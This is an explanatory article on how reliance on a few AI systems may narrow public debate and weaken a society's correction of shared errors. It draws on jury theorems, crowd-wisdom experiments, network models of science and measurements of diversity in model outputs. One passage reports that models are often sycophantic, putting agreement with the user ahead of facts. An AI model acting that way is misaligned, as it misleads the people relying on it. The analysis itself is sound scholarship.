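# Epistemic autonomy and the risk that AI narrows public debate and weakens the correction of shared errors

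## What the concern is and where it comes from

Epistemic autonomy is a person's ability to form, test and revise beliefs using their own judgement, including about whom to trust. Researchers in several fields now ask whether relying heavily on a few AI systems weakens that ability, and whether a society whose members rely on the same systems gets worse at noticing when it is wrong.

Suppose a million people ask the same chatbot in one month whether raising the minimum wage causes job losses. The wording of the replies varies a little, but nearly everyone reads that moderate increases have small effects, that large ones are riskier, and that economists disagree about where the line falls. That may be a fair summary. Twenty years earlier, the same people would have turned to a union newsletter, an employer, a brother-in-law with a café, or one of two newspapers with opposite politics. Many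 of the answers would have been poor, but in different ways, so someone who held one would sooner or later have met someone who held another. If the chatbot's summary omits something important, such as the fact that some employers cut hours instead of staff, a million people all miss it, and few of them will meet anyone who knows about it.

### The argument, link by link

The concern comes down to five claims, each of which needs the ones before it.

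1. People get a growing share of what they know about the world through AI systems that answer, summarise, recommend and draft.
2. The outputs of these systems are alike, across users and to some extent across products.
3. People take the outputs up, in what they believe and in what they write.
4. As they do, fewer people dissent, and fewer check a claim by some independent route.
5. Errors that everybody shares therefore last longer than they otherwise would.

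*AI as Part of Self* (2026), a position paper, supports the opening claim by comparing chatbots with search engines. A search engine returned a ranked list with visible sources and left the user to compare them. A chatbot searches, filters and explains, then gives the user a single synthesis, a change the paper calls "epistemic centralization". The contrast somewhat overstates how much people compared sources, since plenty of them never looked past the top result, and the paper concedes that search was imperfect.

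Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) extend the argument in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*. They argue that AI models learn the frequent patterns in their training text and smooth over the rare ones. People then absorb these patterns into their own writing and reasoning, and that writing becomes training data for later models. The opinion article draws on other researchers' findings and reports no new experiment. It also acknowledges that variety has drawbacks, since people who share no vocabulary or conventions find it hard to coordinate, and a standard language can protect speakers of low-status dialects from prejudice.

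A chain of claims like this is weaker than it seems. If each of the five claims has an 80 per cent chance of holding, provided the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has about a one in three chance (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). This is only a rough guide, because the claims hold by degrees and even a modest fall in dissent would do some harm. The step from shared answers to weaker dissent is probably the most doubtful, since people can start from the same summary and still argue fiercely, and common facts may make the argument better. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) accepts a version of this point. It argues that training a model to be more accurate and less toxic also narrows the range of things it is likely to write, and that this is not a problem in itself. On its account, the problem starts when similar outputs reduce the variety available to people.

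That variety is epistemic diversity, the range of claims, viewpoints and methods available in a group or in a set of texts. It matters here mainly because it helps with collective error correction, the process by which a group detects a false shared belief and replaces it through dissent, testing and argument. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026), which is about populations of AI agents but borrows from the study of human inquiry, argues that reliable groups make mistakes like any others but are better at finding and fixing them. Correction requires someone in a position to see the mistake, a place to say so, and other people who respond when the criticism is good. Diversity helps only with the first of these, so a group can hold many different views and still fail to correct its mistakes.

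People can rely on others and still have epistemic autonomy. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that nobody has the time or the means to master every subject, so everyone depends on the testimony of scientists, journalists and other experts. A patient who chooses a doctor carefully and asks for a second opinion when something sounds off is exercising autonomy. By the same reasoning, a person who consults a chatbot and knows roughly when to doubt it is exercising autonomy too.

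This has an awkward consequence. Autonomy belongs to individuals and diversity to groups, and the two can come apart. A million people could each decide, on good grounds, that the chatbot is the best source they have. None of them has been careless, yet the group has lost most of its independent views of the minimum wage. (The next step, why independence does so much for a group's accuracy, is a matter of formal results about group judgement.)

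### Why accurate answers do not settle it

This concern is distinct from the more familiar one about misinformation (false or misleading content), though the two are easily confused. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review that governments commissioned, treats information as one of several ways in which AI can affect human autonomy. Under that heading, it credits AI systems with making medicine and science easier to follow and with helping people talk through divisive topics. The problems it raises there are about quality: models introduce subtle errors, and they are often sycophantic, meaning they tend to put agreeing with or flattering the user ahead of the facts.

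Better models would resolve much of that concern. They would do little about everyone getting similar answers, and could make that problem worse, because people have more reason to rely on a system that is nearly always right and less reason to check it. In the minimum-wage case, every sentence of the reply can be true, and any harm would come from a million people getting replies that leave out the same things.

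*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a related loss for the individual user. It uses "Epistemia", a term from earlier work, for a condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation, so the user gets an answer without judging it. The paper argues that this does not depend on how often the answer is wrong, partly because generative systems have no internal means of verifying what they write and give answers with no sign of doubt or evidence. That description fits a bare language model better than a chatbot that looks things up and links to its sources. The concern about the user still applies to such a chatbot, though, because links help only the people who open them.

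*Technohybridism* (2026) raises a subtler concern, in which truth remains as accessible as before. People judge claims using familiar distinctions and lines of reasoning, and if these increasingly come from AI output, they stop being an independent standard for judging it. For example, a reader who learned from a chatbot that the minimum-wage question is about job losses will find the chatbot's answer complete if it covers only job losses.

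The convergence described here can happen without anyone trying to manipulate the public, which makes it a different problem from deliberate manipulation. It is enough for a developer to sincerely train for helpful and inoffensive answers and for the public to choose the convenient tool. A government or company could exploit the dependence once it existed, but exposing the propagandist would still leave a million people relying on the same source, which they chose for sensible reasons.

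### How the systems produce an answer

A language model is an AI system trained to predict text. It learns from an enormous body of writing to estimate which token (a word or a piece of one) is likely to come next, and it answers a question by producing one token after another. After this stage, a model can continue text but doesn't handle conversation well, so developers add preference tuning, in which human or automated raters judge candidate answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Many products also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches for relevant documents and places them in the model's input, and the model writes its answer from them instead of from its training alone. AI summaries in search engines generally work this way, as do chatbots when they search the web. Convergence could arise at any of these stages, through training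 text that many models share, raters with similar tastes, or searches that return the same few documents. Sourati and colleagues cite findings that preference tuning reduces variety of style and expression.

### How many people use them

According to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), more than 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week in early December 2026, and over 100 million were paying for it. That is roughly one person in seven worldwide. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* reports that ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, had claimed one billion weekly users in August and 1.2 billion by late September, so either growth slowed in the autumn or the company kept quoting a round number.

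Google reaches even more people. In May 2026, AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results, had over 2.5 billion monthly users, and AI Mode, which answers in conversation, had over a billion, according to company figures cited in PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. By October the Gemini app, Google's chatbot, had also reached a billion users, and Google was merging AI Overviews, AI Mode and ordinary search into one experience, as The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* reports. The merger matters for autonomy because people who open a chatbot make at least a small decision about whom to ask, whereas people who type into a search box, as they have for twenty years, may get an AI answer without making any such decision.

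These figures come from the companies themselves. They overlap, and they count people regardless of topic, so someone asking for a soup recipe counts as much as someone asking about the minimum wage. OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT handles one search-like query for every five of Google's is more relevant but harder to assess, because the company has not disclosed its method or the Google figure it used. Ahrefs, a search-marketing firm, estimated the ratio at about 12 per cent, using data from mid-2025.

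A much smaller share of people use chatbots for news. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* summarises the Reuters Institute's Digital News Report 2026, a large international survey. Weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7 to 10 per cent in a year, and 1 per cent of respondents called a chatbot their main source. Weekly use was 17 per cent among people aged 18 to 24 and 5 per cent in the oldest group. It was also above average at the political extremes (16 per cent on the far left, 15 per cent on the far right), which one of the researchers attributed to a stronger interest in news. At these rates, a million people could realistically ask one chatbot about a disputed policy, but the public is not yet close to learning its politics mainly from chatbots.

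The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (2025), an earlier survey of six countries, found that weekly use of AI systems for any purpose rose from 18 to 34 per cent in a year. Looking for information overtook making text and images as the main reason for using them. Use for news doubled from 3 to 6 per cent.

The evidence on whether people check what they read is mixed. The Decoder reports that only 4 per cent of respondents often or always click through from chatbots to the original sources, against 19 per cent for search engines. But the 4 per cent is a share of everyone surveyed, most of whom do not get news from a chatbot, so it is a poor guide to those who do. The 2025 survey has better figures for AI answers within search. A third of people said that they consistently follow the links, and 28 per cent that they rarely or never do, according to the Social Science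 Research Council's summary. Many respondents told the Reuters Institute that they verify answers on health or politics in particular. People may well overstate how often they check, but the evidence does not support the idea that checking has already collapsed.

Among people who use chatbots for news, 33 per cent use them to check whether a news source is reliable. The Decoder notes that this practice ranks especially high where press freedom is low, as in Hong Kong and Turkey, and where trust in news is low, as in Hungary and Romania. These users let a chatbot make part of the judgement about whom to trust, which bears on how autonomy is defined. They may also gain an outside check on a captured press, which would make them more autonomous than before.

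People who never use a chatbot still encounter AI-written text. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that about 9 per cent of published US news articles were partly or entirely written by AI.

### From Mill to AI risk

John Stuart Mill made the classic case for disagreement in *On Liberty* (1859). A suppressed opinion may be true, in which case people lose the chance to replace an error with the truth. More often, it contains part of the truth that the prevailing opinion lacks. Suppressing even a wholly false opinion does harm, because a correct belief that nobody contests becomes a prejudice, which people hold without knowing the grounds for it. Mill's case rests on his view that people are not especially reliable but can correct their mistakes through discussion and experience. He thought experience alone was not enough, because someone has to explain what the facts mean. This is why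 he wrote of hearing every variety of opinion that "no wise man ever acquired his wisdom in any mode but this", a remark Sourati and colleagues quote.

Mill also complained of something close to homogenisation. He wrote that his contemporaries increasingly read, heard and saw the same things. He attributed this to schooling, better communications and trade, and above all to the power of public opinion. But he thought that as knowledge improves, more doctrines cease to be seriously disputed, and he called that narrowing of opinion both inevitable and indispensable. He still regretted losing the understanding that comes from having to defend a belief, and hoped teachers would find another way to foster it.

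Mill's argument applies imperfectly to AI. He was concerned with censorship and social pressure, but a chatbot silences nobody, and a dissenting economist's paper is still online. His argument carries over only if neglect can have the same effect as suppression. Andrew Peterson's idea of knowledge collapse, a progressive narrowing of the knowledge people can reach, explains how it could. As *Narrowing the Horizon* presents the idea, AI answers become so much easier to get than alternatives such as a library that people stop encountering what those answers leave out.

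In the twentieth century the worry was about newspapers and broadcasting, where a few editors chose what millions saw. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw made this concern measurable in 1972, when they found that the issues voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, thought important closely matched those the news media covered most. They called this agenda-setting. Eli Pariser raised the opposite concern in *The Filter Bubble* (2011), that personalised ranking would show each reader different information and leave citizens with too little in common.

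Writers on AI have inherited both fears, but the two conflict: a chatbot that tells each user what that user already thinks does not give a million people the same framing. Both could happen if personalisation changed an answer's tone and sympathies but not its underlying selection of facts, though this would need to be measured.

The idea entered discussions of AI risk from more than one source. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill considered the long-term future and warned that advanced AI could fix a society's prevailing values in place. In 2024, Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett warned that scientists who rely on AI could end up in "monocultures of knowing", in which some methods and perspectives crowd out the rest. By 2026, researchers at AI companies were also studying the subject. Marchal and colleagues at Google warn of lost skills and "epistemic drift" if AI agents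 take over more of the work of producing and sorting knowledge, though they also expect well-designed agents to improve collective decisions.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes a possible AI "expert on tap" that would brief citizens before they meet, answer factual questions from balanced material chosen in advance, and help human mediators find common ground. Most people have never had an expert to call about a subject like the minimum wage, so this would make them better able to test what they hear. As the paper says, the AI would have to pick the most relevant facts from a vast body of knowledge and present them neutrally. Every citizen in the room would be relying on the same selection.

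## How groups correct their mistakes, and why independent views matter

A society can be right about something most of its members know little about, because their mistakes partly cancel out. It can also correct a shared mistake because someone keeps testing the accepted view. Giving everyone the same AI briefing could interfere with both processes. The mathematics of how mistakes cancel out goes back to the eighteenth century and is mostly settled, while the models of testing are recent and more disputed.

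### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, considered a group that chooses by majority vote between two answers, one of them correct. He assumed that every voter has the same probability of choosing correctly, that this probability is above one half, and that the voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these conditions, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right, and the majority's probability of being right approaches 1 as the group grows.

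If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75 per cent of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98 per cent. If each voter is right only 51 per cent of the time, it takes about 10,000 voters to reach 98 per cent. Each vote is like the toss of a coin weighted slightly towards the right answer, and the more tosses there are, the more likely it is that most of them land on the right side. If each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, the effect reverses, and the majority in a group of 101 is right about 2 per cent of the time.

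The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters' judgments may not be independent even if the voters never influence each other. Jurors who vote by secret ballot, for example, will still tend to be wrong together if they heard the same lying witness. Shared evidence, shared concepts and even a hot, noisy room can all have this effect. Similarly, a million people who ask the same chatbot about the minimum wage could make the same mistake without ever speaking to each other.

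Suppose that the shared evidence is sound in two cases out of three, and that each voter is right 80 per cent of the time when it is sound and 20 per cent when it misleads, or 60 per cent overall. The majority of a million such voters is right about two times in three, only slightly more often than a single voter, because adding voters cannot correct a fault in evidence they all share. Treating their votes as independent and applying Condorcet's theorem would wrongly suggest that the majority is almost always right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general result, due to Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, that a very large group is right about as often as its shared evidence supports the correct answer.

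People can also come to share a source by copying the same person. In a model from 1989, each voter copies an opinion leader with probability c and otherwise votes independently. Suppose the electorate is very large, its members are right 60 per cent of the time on their own, and the leader is right 90 per cent of the time. When the leader is wrong, only 0.6 × (1 − c) of the electorate votes correctly, which is less than half once c exceeds one sixth. If one voter in five copies, the electorate is therefore wrong whenever the leader is, which is 10 per cent of the time. Without copying, it would almost never be wrong.

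Copying does far more good where people tend to be mistaken. If the same voters were right only 40 per cent of the time on their own, the majority would nearly always be wrong. Once more than a sixth of them copied the leader, the majority would be right nine times in ten. Whether a widely used source helps or harms a majority therefore depends heavily on what people would have believed without it, which differs from one question to the next.

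### How many opinions a crowd is worth

A simple formula shows how much a group loses when its errors are correlated. Suppose that n judges estimate some quantity. Their errors all have the same variance, σ² (a measure of how widely the errors scatter), and the errors of any two judges have correlation r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. The error of the group's average then has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. For m fully independent judges it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

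m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 1,000 judges and a correlation of 0.1, m is 1,000 divided by 100.9, or about 10. Few people would notice such a weak correlation in a conversation, but it cuts the group's effective size by 99 per cent. Recruiting more people barely helps, because m can never exceed 1/r, a limit that Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler, who studied how to combine forecasts, pointed out in 1985. A million judges with the same correlation still count as about 10, but cutting the correlation to 0.01 makes the original 1,000 count as about 91. The same formula applies to a panel of AI models that make the same mistakes.

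The r in the formula is the correlation between people's errors, so nothing is lost when people agree because they are all right. The formula is also little help in judging how bad things are now compared with the past. Readers of the same partisan newspaper shared errors too, so a public of millions may have amounted to a handful of independent opinions long before chatbots. AI might therefore reduce the number from a handful to one or two, rather than from a million, but that would still be a serious loss.

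### When everyone improves and the group gets worse

For numerical estimates, Scott Page, a social scientist who works on complex systems, made a simple identity well known in his book *The Difference* (2007):

squared error of the group average = average squared individual error − variance of the estimates

The variance here is the average squared distance of the estimates from the group's average, so it measures how much the members differ. The identity follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any set of estimates, independent or not.

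Suppose the true value is 100 and four people estimate 80, 90, 120 and 130. An AI system then suggests 115, and each person moves halfway towards it.

| | Before | After moving halfway to 115 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 80, 90, 120, 130 | 97.5, 102.5, 117.5, 122.5 |
| Group average | 105 | 110 |
| Average squared individual error | 450 | 206.25 |
| Variance of the estimates | 425 | 106.25 |
| Squared error of the group average | 25 | 100 |

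All four people end up closer to the truth, and the average individual error falls by more than half, but the group's error quadruples. The original mistakes were on both sides of 100 and nearly cancelled out, while the suggestion moved everyone's estimate towards the same point above 100.

The suggestion of 115 was more accurate than three of the four people's guesses, so those three had reason to trust it over their own. But it was less accurate than the group's average of 105, which none of them could see. Any suggestion between 85 and 105 would have reduced the error of the group average or left it unchanged, and any other would have increased it. A developer who shows that a system is more accurate than the typical user therefore has not shown that it improves what users conclude together.

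This matters more when something combines the estimates, as elections, market prices and committee decisions roughly do. When four patients each decide about their own treatment, nobody averages their views, so the fall in individual error is a straightforward gain.

### What experiments with crowds have found

The best-known experimental evidence that influence worsens a crowd's judgement comes from a Zurich study, *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011). The researchers put 144 students into groups of 12 and paid them for accurate answers to six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders were recorded in Switzerland in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles and answered each question five times. Between attempts they saw the average of their group's answers, every individual answer, or nothing, depending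 on the condition.

Students who saw other people's answers gave estimates that were closer together, but the error of the group's combined estimate hardly changed. The true answer also tended to fall nearer the edge of the group's range. On a scale from 6, when the truth lay between the two middle estimates, to 0, when it lay outside the range, social information lowered the score by about one point. The students also grew more confident. An outsider who consulted such a group would have found its members confident and in close agreement, and would probably have trusted them more without good reason.

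That harms error correction, since visible disagreement is one of the main signs that a question needs another look. But the data don't show that influence undermines the crowd's accuracy. Lorenz and colleagues themselves note that the group error fell slightly, especially among students who saw only the average. If variance falls while group error stays the same, Page's identity implies that individual error falls too. Simon Farrell found this drop in individual error in a 2011 reanalysis.

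The group's accuracy in the experiment also depended heavily on how its answers were combined. The ordinary average of the first guesses was 838 murders, against a true figure of 198, because a few students guessed enormous numbers. The geometric mean, which averages guesses on a logarithmic scale and so gives less weight to huge ones, was 174. The researchers used the logarithmic scale for their main comparisons. On the ordinary scale, the average was closer to the truth than the individual guesses in only about a fifth of cases, so there was little crowd wisdom to undermine.

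Six years later, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) reported nearly the opposite in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*. They randomly assigned people to a decentralised network, where everyone had the same number of contacts; a centralised network, where one member had far more influence than the rest; or a control group, where people revised their answers without seeing anyone else's. The tasks were of the same general kind, such as estimating the number of gumballs in a jar. They found that influence reliably improved the group's estimate in decentralised networks. Becker's doctoral thesis, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (2018), reports that groups in centralised networks were as likely to get worse as to get better.

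Their explanation builds on a model by the statistician Morris DeGroot, in which each person's new estimate is a weighted average of their old one and their contacts' estimates. If everybody has equal influence, the group converges on its original average, so the average stays as accurate as it was. In the experiments, however, more accurate people revised their estimates less, which gave them more influence and pulled the average towards the truth.

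Suppose the four people above, without AI, each move halfway to the group average of 105. The average stays at 105, so its squared error stays at 25, although the average squared error of the individual estimates falls from 450 to about 131. If the person who said 90, the most accurate of the four, keeps that estimate while the other three move halfway, the group average becomes about 103 and its squared error falls to about 10.

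The gain is fragile. Becker did not reproduce it in a second experiment, on financial forecasts, where individuals improved but the groups' averages did not change. He could not rule out an effect too small to detect. The gain also depends on accurate people knowing that they are accurate, or at least acting as if they do. A chatbot that sounds equally sure on every subject might persuade well-informed people to change their answers as readily as everyone else, and the gain would then disappear.

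A system that everyone consults sits at the centre of a centralised network, which this evidence suggests is the worst arrangement. But *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022), which combined four experiments with 2,885 participants, including those of Lorenz and Becker, found that the better network depends on how people's first guesses are distributed. Decentralised groups do better when the guesses form a roughly normal bell curve. If a few people guess wildly high, as they did about Swiss murders, centralised groups do better, because those few pull the average far too high and a central person chosen at random is unlikely to be one of them.

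Some of that advantage probably comes from judging groups by their mean, since the wild guesses would also have had little effect on a median. Even so, a central source can protect a public from its own worst errors, though it also passes on any errors the source makes. All these experiments also used numerical questions with known answers. Public disputes rarely involve numerical questions or known answers, and participants in these studies never had to notice that a question left something out.

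### Why fast agreement can stop a search

Averaging combines what people already believe. Scientists must also decide what to investigate, and their agreement affects which evidence they collect. Kevin Zollman, a philosopher of science, modelled this in 2007, building on work by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal.

In a simple version, doctors have an old treatment that works half the time and a new one that works either slightly more or slightly less often, but nobody knows which. Each doctor starts with a different degree of confidence in the new treatment. In each of many rounds, she gives patients whichever treatment seems better to her, then uses the rules of probability to update her view based on her own results and those of the colleagues whose work she sees.

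Doctors who wrongly favour the new treatment keep using it, so their results eventually show that it is worse. But doctors who wrongly favour the old one learn nothing more about the new one. If an unlucky run of early results leads all of them to switch back, nobody produces more evidence about the new treatment, and the community never corrects its mistake.

In a network where everyone sees everything, all the doctors see a run of unlucky results at once and may all give up on the new treatment. In a ring, where each doctor sees only two colleagues' results, the bad results spread slowly, so a doctor who hasn't seen them may keep testing the treatment long enough to show that it works. Zollman found that the ring reached the truth more often, but more slowly, than the fully connected network.

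In 2010 he illustrated the problem with stomach ulcers. Some doctors had suspected a bacterial cause since the nineteenth century. In 1954 a large study of stomach samples found no bacteria, apparently because its method could not detect them. Most researchers then dropped the idea for about thirty years, until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it. They later won a Nobel Prize. The 1954 study was honest work and most people reacted to it sensibly, but the field had too few researchers who had missed it or did not believe it.

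Zollman also found that stubbornness can replace isolation, because scientists who start with strong opinions keep testing different options even when everybody shares every result. But when stubborn scientists also communicate little, they stay divided for too long. Ideally, disagreement lasts until the evidence is good and then ends.

Researchers disagree about how often real science looks like this. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed in 2017 that limited communication helps only in a fairly narrow range of cases, where there are few researchers, each study is small and the options differ only slightly. On easier problems, the connected network is faster and about as reliable. The model is therefore not a general reason to slow the spread of information, but it is a reason to worry about hard questions where early evidence is limited or misleading, if the people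 who choose what to study all start from the same AI summary of that evidence. A shared summary matters much less for people who only read about the subject, because they don't run tests.

### Whether diversity beats ability

Lu Hong and Page made a bolder claim in 2004, which Page later popularised as "diversity trumps ability". They simulated problem solvers searching a ring of 2,000 positions, each with a random value, for the highest one. Each solver had three step sizes, such as 2, 5 and 11. From its current position it tried each step in turn, moved whenever that led to a higher value, and stopped when no step helped. In a group, one solver searched until it got stuck, and the next carried on from there. Groups of ten solvers picked at random finished about two points higher, on a scale of 100, than groups of the ten best, because the best solvers used similar steps and got stuck in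 the same places.

Hong and Page also proved that a random group of a certain size will outperform an equally large group of the best individuals, provided the pool of solvers is large enough and two assumptions hold. The assumptions are that no single solver always finds the best answer, and that for every answer except the best, some solver can improve on it.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson published a scathing reply in 2014. Her main objection was that the theorem is trivial without its notation. In a large enough pool, the "best" solvers are all copies of one solver, who by assumption sometimes gets stuck. The random group is large enough that, also by assumption, someone in it can escape each dead end. So the theorem compares a team that can always make progress with a team of copies that cannot, and shows little about diversity or ability among people. She attributed the simulation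 result to randomness, which computer scientists have long used to improve searches.

Later work partly defended the simulation. Daniel Singer argued in 2019 that the variety of the solvers' methods explains the result better than the randomness of their selection. In the same year, Patrick Grim and colleagues varied the problem and found that the best individuals often won when neighbouring positions on the ring had similar values, so that skill on one part carried over to another. Most real expertise carries over between similar problems in this way, which is why hospitals choose surgeons for their skill.

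Thompson's criticism shows that writers are wrong to cite the theorem as proof that diverse groups beat experts. But the trivial version of the theorem is the one that bears on AI. A thousand copies of an excellent solver get stuck exactly where one does. Similarly, if a thousand analysts use the same assistant for the difficult step in their work, having a thousand of them adds little at that step, however good the assistant is.

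### Where variety stops helping

Variety is not good in itself. If a fifth person who guesses 300 joins the original four, the variance rises from 425 to 6,424, but the squared error of the group average also rises, from 25 to 1,936. Page's identity still holds because the average individual error rises even more than the variance. Different views help when the people who hold them have some competence and make different mistakes. In a majority vote, adding voters who do worse than chance can make the result much less reliable.

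A group also needs a way to pick out the better answers. Hong and Page's solvers can always tell which of two answers is better. Committees often can't, and they may not be able to distinguish a member who has the right answer from one who is badly wrong. Groups can learn whose judgment to trust over time. In simulations for *Dynamical networks of influence in small group discussions*, simple averaging beat discussion when members had similar skills, but discussion eventually did better in groups that mixed good and bad performers, because members learned whom to follow. They can learn this only if they sometimes find out who was right. On a question like the long-run effect of a minimum wage, that feedback may take years or never come.

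Good error correction can also make people's views converge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when people with different evidence talk, the group becomes more uniform while each member comes to draw on a wider range of sources. This is very different from a group whose members agree because they all began with one source, but the two groups might look the same in a survey of opinions.

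Some agreement is useful whatever its content. Sourati and colleagues, for example, say people need a shared vocabulary to coordinate. In *The Variance Paradox*, Ghafouri (2025) goes further, arguing that the standardised language of AI output could help ideas move between fields and combine in new ways. He offers a framework but no measurements of his own, and he expects the benefit only where people treat the output as raw material to develop further.

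## Why AI models give similar answers, and how similar they are

Copies of one model share its mistakes, but people who use different companies' models might get a wider range of opinions. How wide depends on how the companies train their models. Most research on how much the models' answers overlap is recent, and researchers still disagree about how to measure it.

### Where the similarity comes from

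AI companies train their models on much of the same text. Many use Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Nearly half of its pages are in English, which is the first language of about one person in twenty. A model therefore learns about events in South Korea or Ethiopia largely from text written in English. On any subject, the training text also includes far more from people who publish a lot online than from people who don't.

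A model can learn to predict this text without reducing its variety. If 60 per cent of writers compare time to a river, a perfect predictor would make that comparison 60 per cent of the time. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that training a model on example answers can leave its output less or more varied than the examples, depending on the model and the data. In practice, though, models learn a claim better the more often they see it, so a model may fluently reproduce an argument that appears on a hundred thousand pages and retain almost nothing of one that appears on three.

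Preference tuning narrows the range of answers more consistently. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as concentrating probability on a small set of preferred responses. The researchers who proposed verbalized sampling, a way of prompting a model for several answers and their probabilities, attributed part of this effect to what they call typicality bias in raters. When two answers are equally correct, raters tend to prefer the one the model was already more likely to give before tuning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that people systematically prefer familiar text to novel text, so the problem lies in the data and not only in the training algorithm.

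A little algebra shows how a slight preference can have a large effect. Developers usually reward a model for answers that raters like and penalise it for moving away from its original behaviour. The best trade-off multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose raters find several answers equally good, but typicality bias adds α times the logarithm of an answer's original probability to its reward. Then:

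new probability ∝ (original probability)^(1 + α/β)

If α is 0.3 and β is 0.1, the exponent is 4. Three equally good answers that started with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent then end up with about 87, 11 and 2 per cent. Collecting more ratings would not solve this, because the new raters would have the same bias.

Automated raters probably also make models' answers more similar. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 31,250 human judgements of answers to open-ended questions, with 25 people judging each item. They compared these with the scores of reward models, which rate answers in place of people during training. The scores matched the average human ratings much less closely when people found the answers about equally good or disagreed about them. A developer who trains on such scores can therefore push a model towards one of several answers that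 people like equally.

Similarity can also come from the way a product picks words. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. The software raises the model's probabilities to the power of 1/temperature and rescales them. At a temperature of 0.5, a token with a 50 per cent chance rises to 66 per cent if the only other options have 30 and 20 per cent. At zero, the software always takes the most likely token. Low temperatures make a product more predictable, but they can't be the main cause of similar answers, because Jiang and colleagues found heavy repetition at a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

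Jiang and colleagues suggest that different companies' models may also be alike because the companies share sources of data or train on synthetic data, meaning text that other models wrote. They could not test either explanation because companies keep the details of their training secret.

### Counting the claims in AI answers

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest measurement of epistemic diversity in AI output so far. It covers 27 models from four families (Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's GPT) and 155 topics. The topics include general ones, such as nuclear weapons and universal basic income, and others tied to 12 countries, such as the Falklands War and K-pop.

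Each topic had 200 prompts based on requests from real users, such as asking for an essay. Each model answered every prompt twice, once from its training alone and once with retrieval-augmented generation, using paragraphs from the top 20 search results. This produced about 1.7 million responses. Another model then split each response into separate claims about the topic, about 70 million in total.

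The next step was to group claims that mean the same thing. Two claims went into the same group only if each implied the other, according to a model built to detect whether one sentence follows from another. This test is stricter than checking whether two sentences are about the same thing. For example, "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and its negation score 0.94 out of 1 on a common measure of similarity, although they contradict each other. The grouping was good but imperfect. In a check of sample groups, about 14 per cent of the ungrouped claims should have been in a group.

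To turn the groups into a score, Wright and colleagues used Hill-Shannon diversity, which ecologists use to measure the variety of species in a habitat. If p is the share of all claims that belong to a given group, the score is:

exp(−Σ p ln p)

where the sum runs over all the groups. Four equally common claims score 4. If one claim has a share of 85 per cent and three others have 5 per cent each, the score is only 1.8, because someone who reads a claim at random will nearly always get the same one. The score can therefore be read as the number of equally common claims that would give the same variety, and a doubled score means twice the variety.

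A fair comparison also has to allow for claims that a sample misses. Suppose one model can produce a few hundred distinct claims about K-pop and another can produce many thousands. A sample of 5,000 claims will include nearly all of the first model's distinct claims but miss many of the second's, so samples of equal size make the difference between the models look smaller than it is. Wright and colleagues estimated each sample's coverage, the share of the model's total output that belongs to groups of claims already seen in the sample. Coverage is roughly one minus the share of claims that appeared only once. If 200 claims in a sample of 1,000 appear only once, coverage is about 80 per cent, so roughly one in five further claims would be new. They then reduced the samples to the same coverage before comparing them.

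For comparison, they collected up to 40 pages from a Google search on each topic, which they ran from the United States in January 2026 for a revised version of the paper. The results differ greatly between systems:

| Source of claims | Average diversity |
|---|---|
| Typical model, from training alone | about 940 |
| Typical model, with retrieval | about 1,600 |
| GPT-5, the most varied model | 2,621 |
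| Google search results | 3,110 |

Search scored higher than every model, and the typical model without retrieval scored less than a third of search's score. Search results also had lower coverage than the model samples, so the true gap is probably wider.

Search is 18.7 per cent more diverse than GPT-5 (3,110 divided by 2,621 is 1.187), which makes GPT-5 about 16 per cent less diverse than search. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), a press release about the study, reversed the comparison and described GPT-5's information as at least 18.7 per cent less varied than Google's. The difference is small, but the figure also covers only GPT-5, the best model.

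Diversity rose over time in every family except Qwen, with the biggest jumps in Gemma 3 and GPT-5. That is evidence against a steady decline, at least between late 2022 and August 2025. But larger models were less diverse than smaller ones. Small models scored about 220 points higher than medium ones, and large models about 190 points lower. Wright and colleagues suspect that larger models memorise more and so repeat the same material whenever a topic comes up. Some of the small models' extra variety may also be mistakes, since the score counts false claims the same as true ones.

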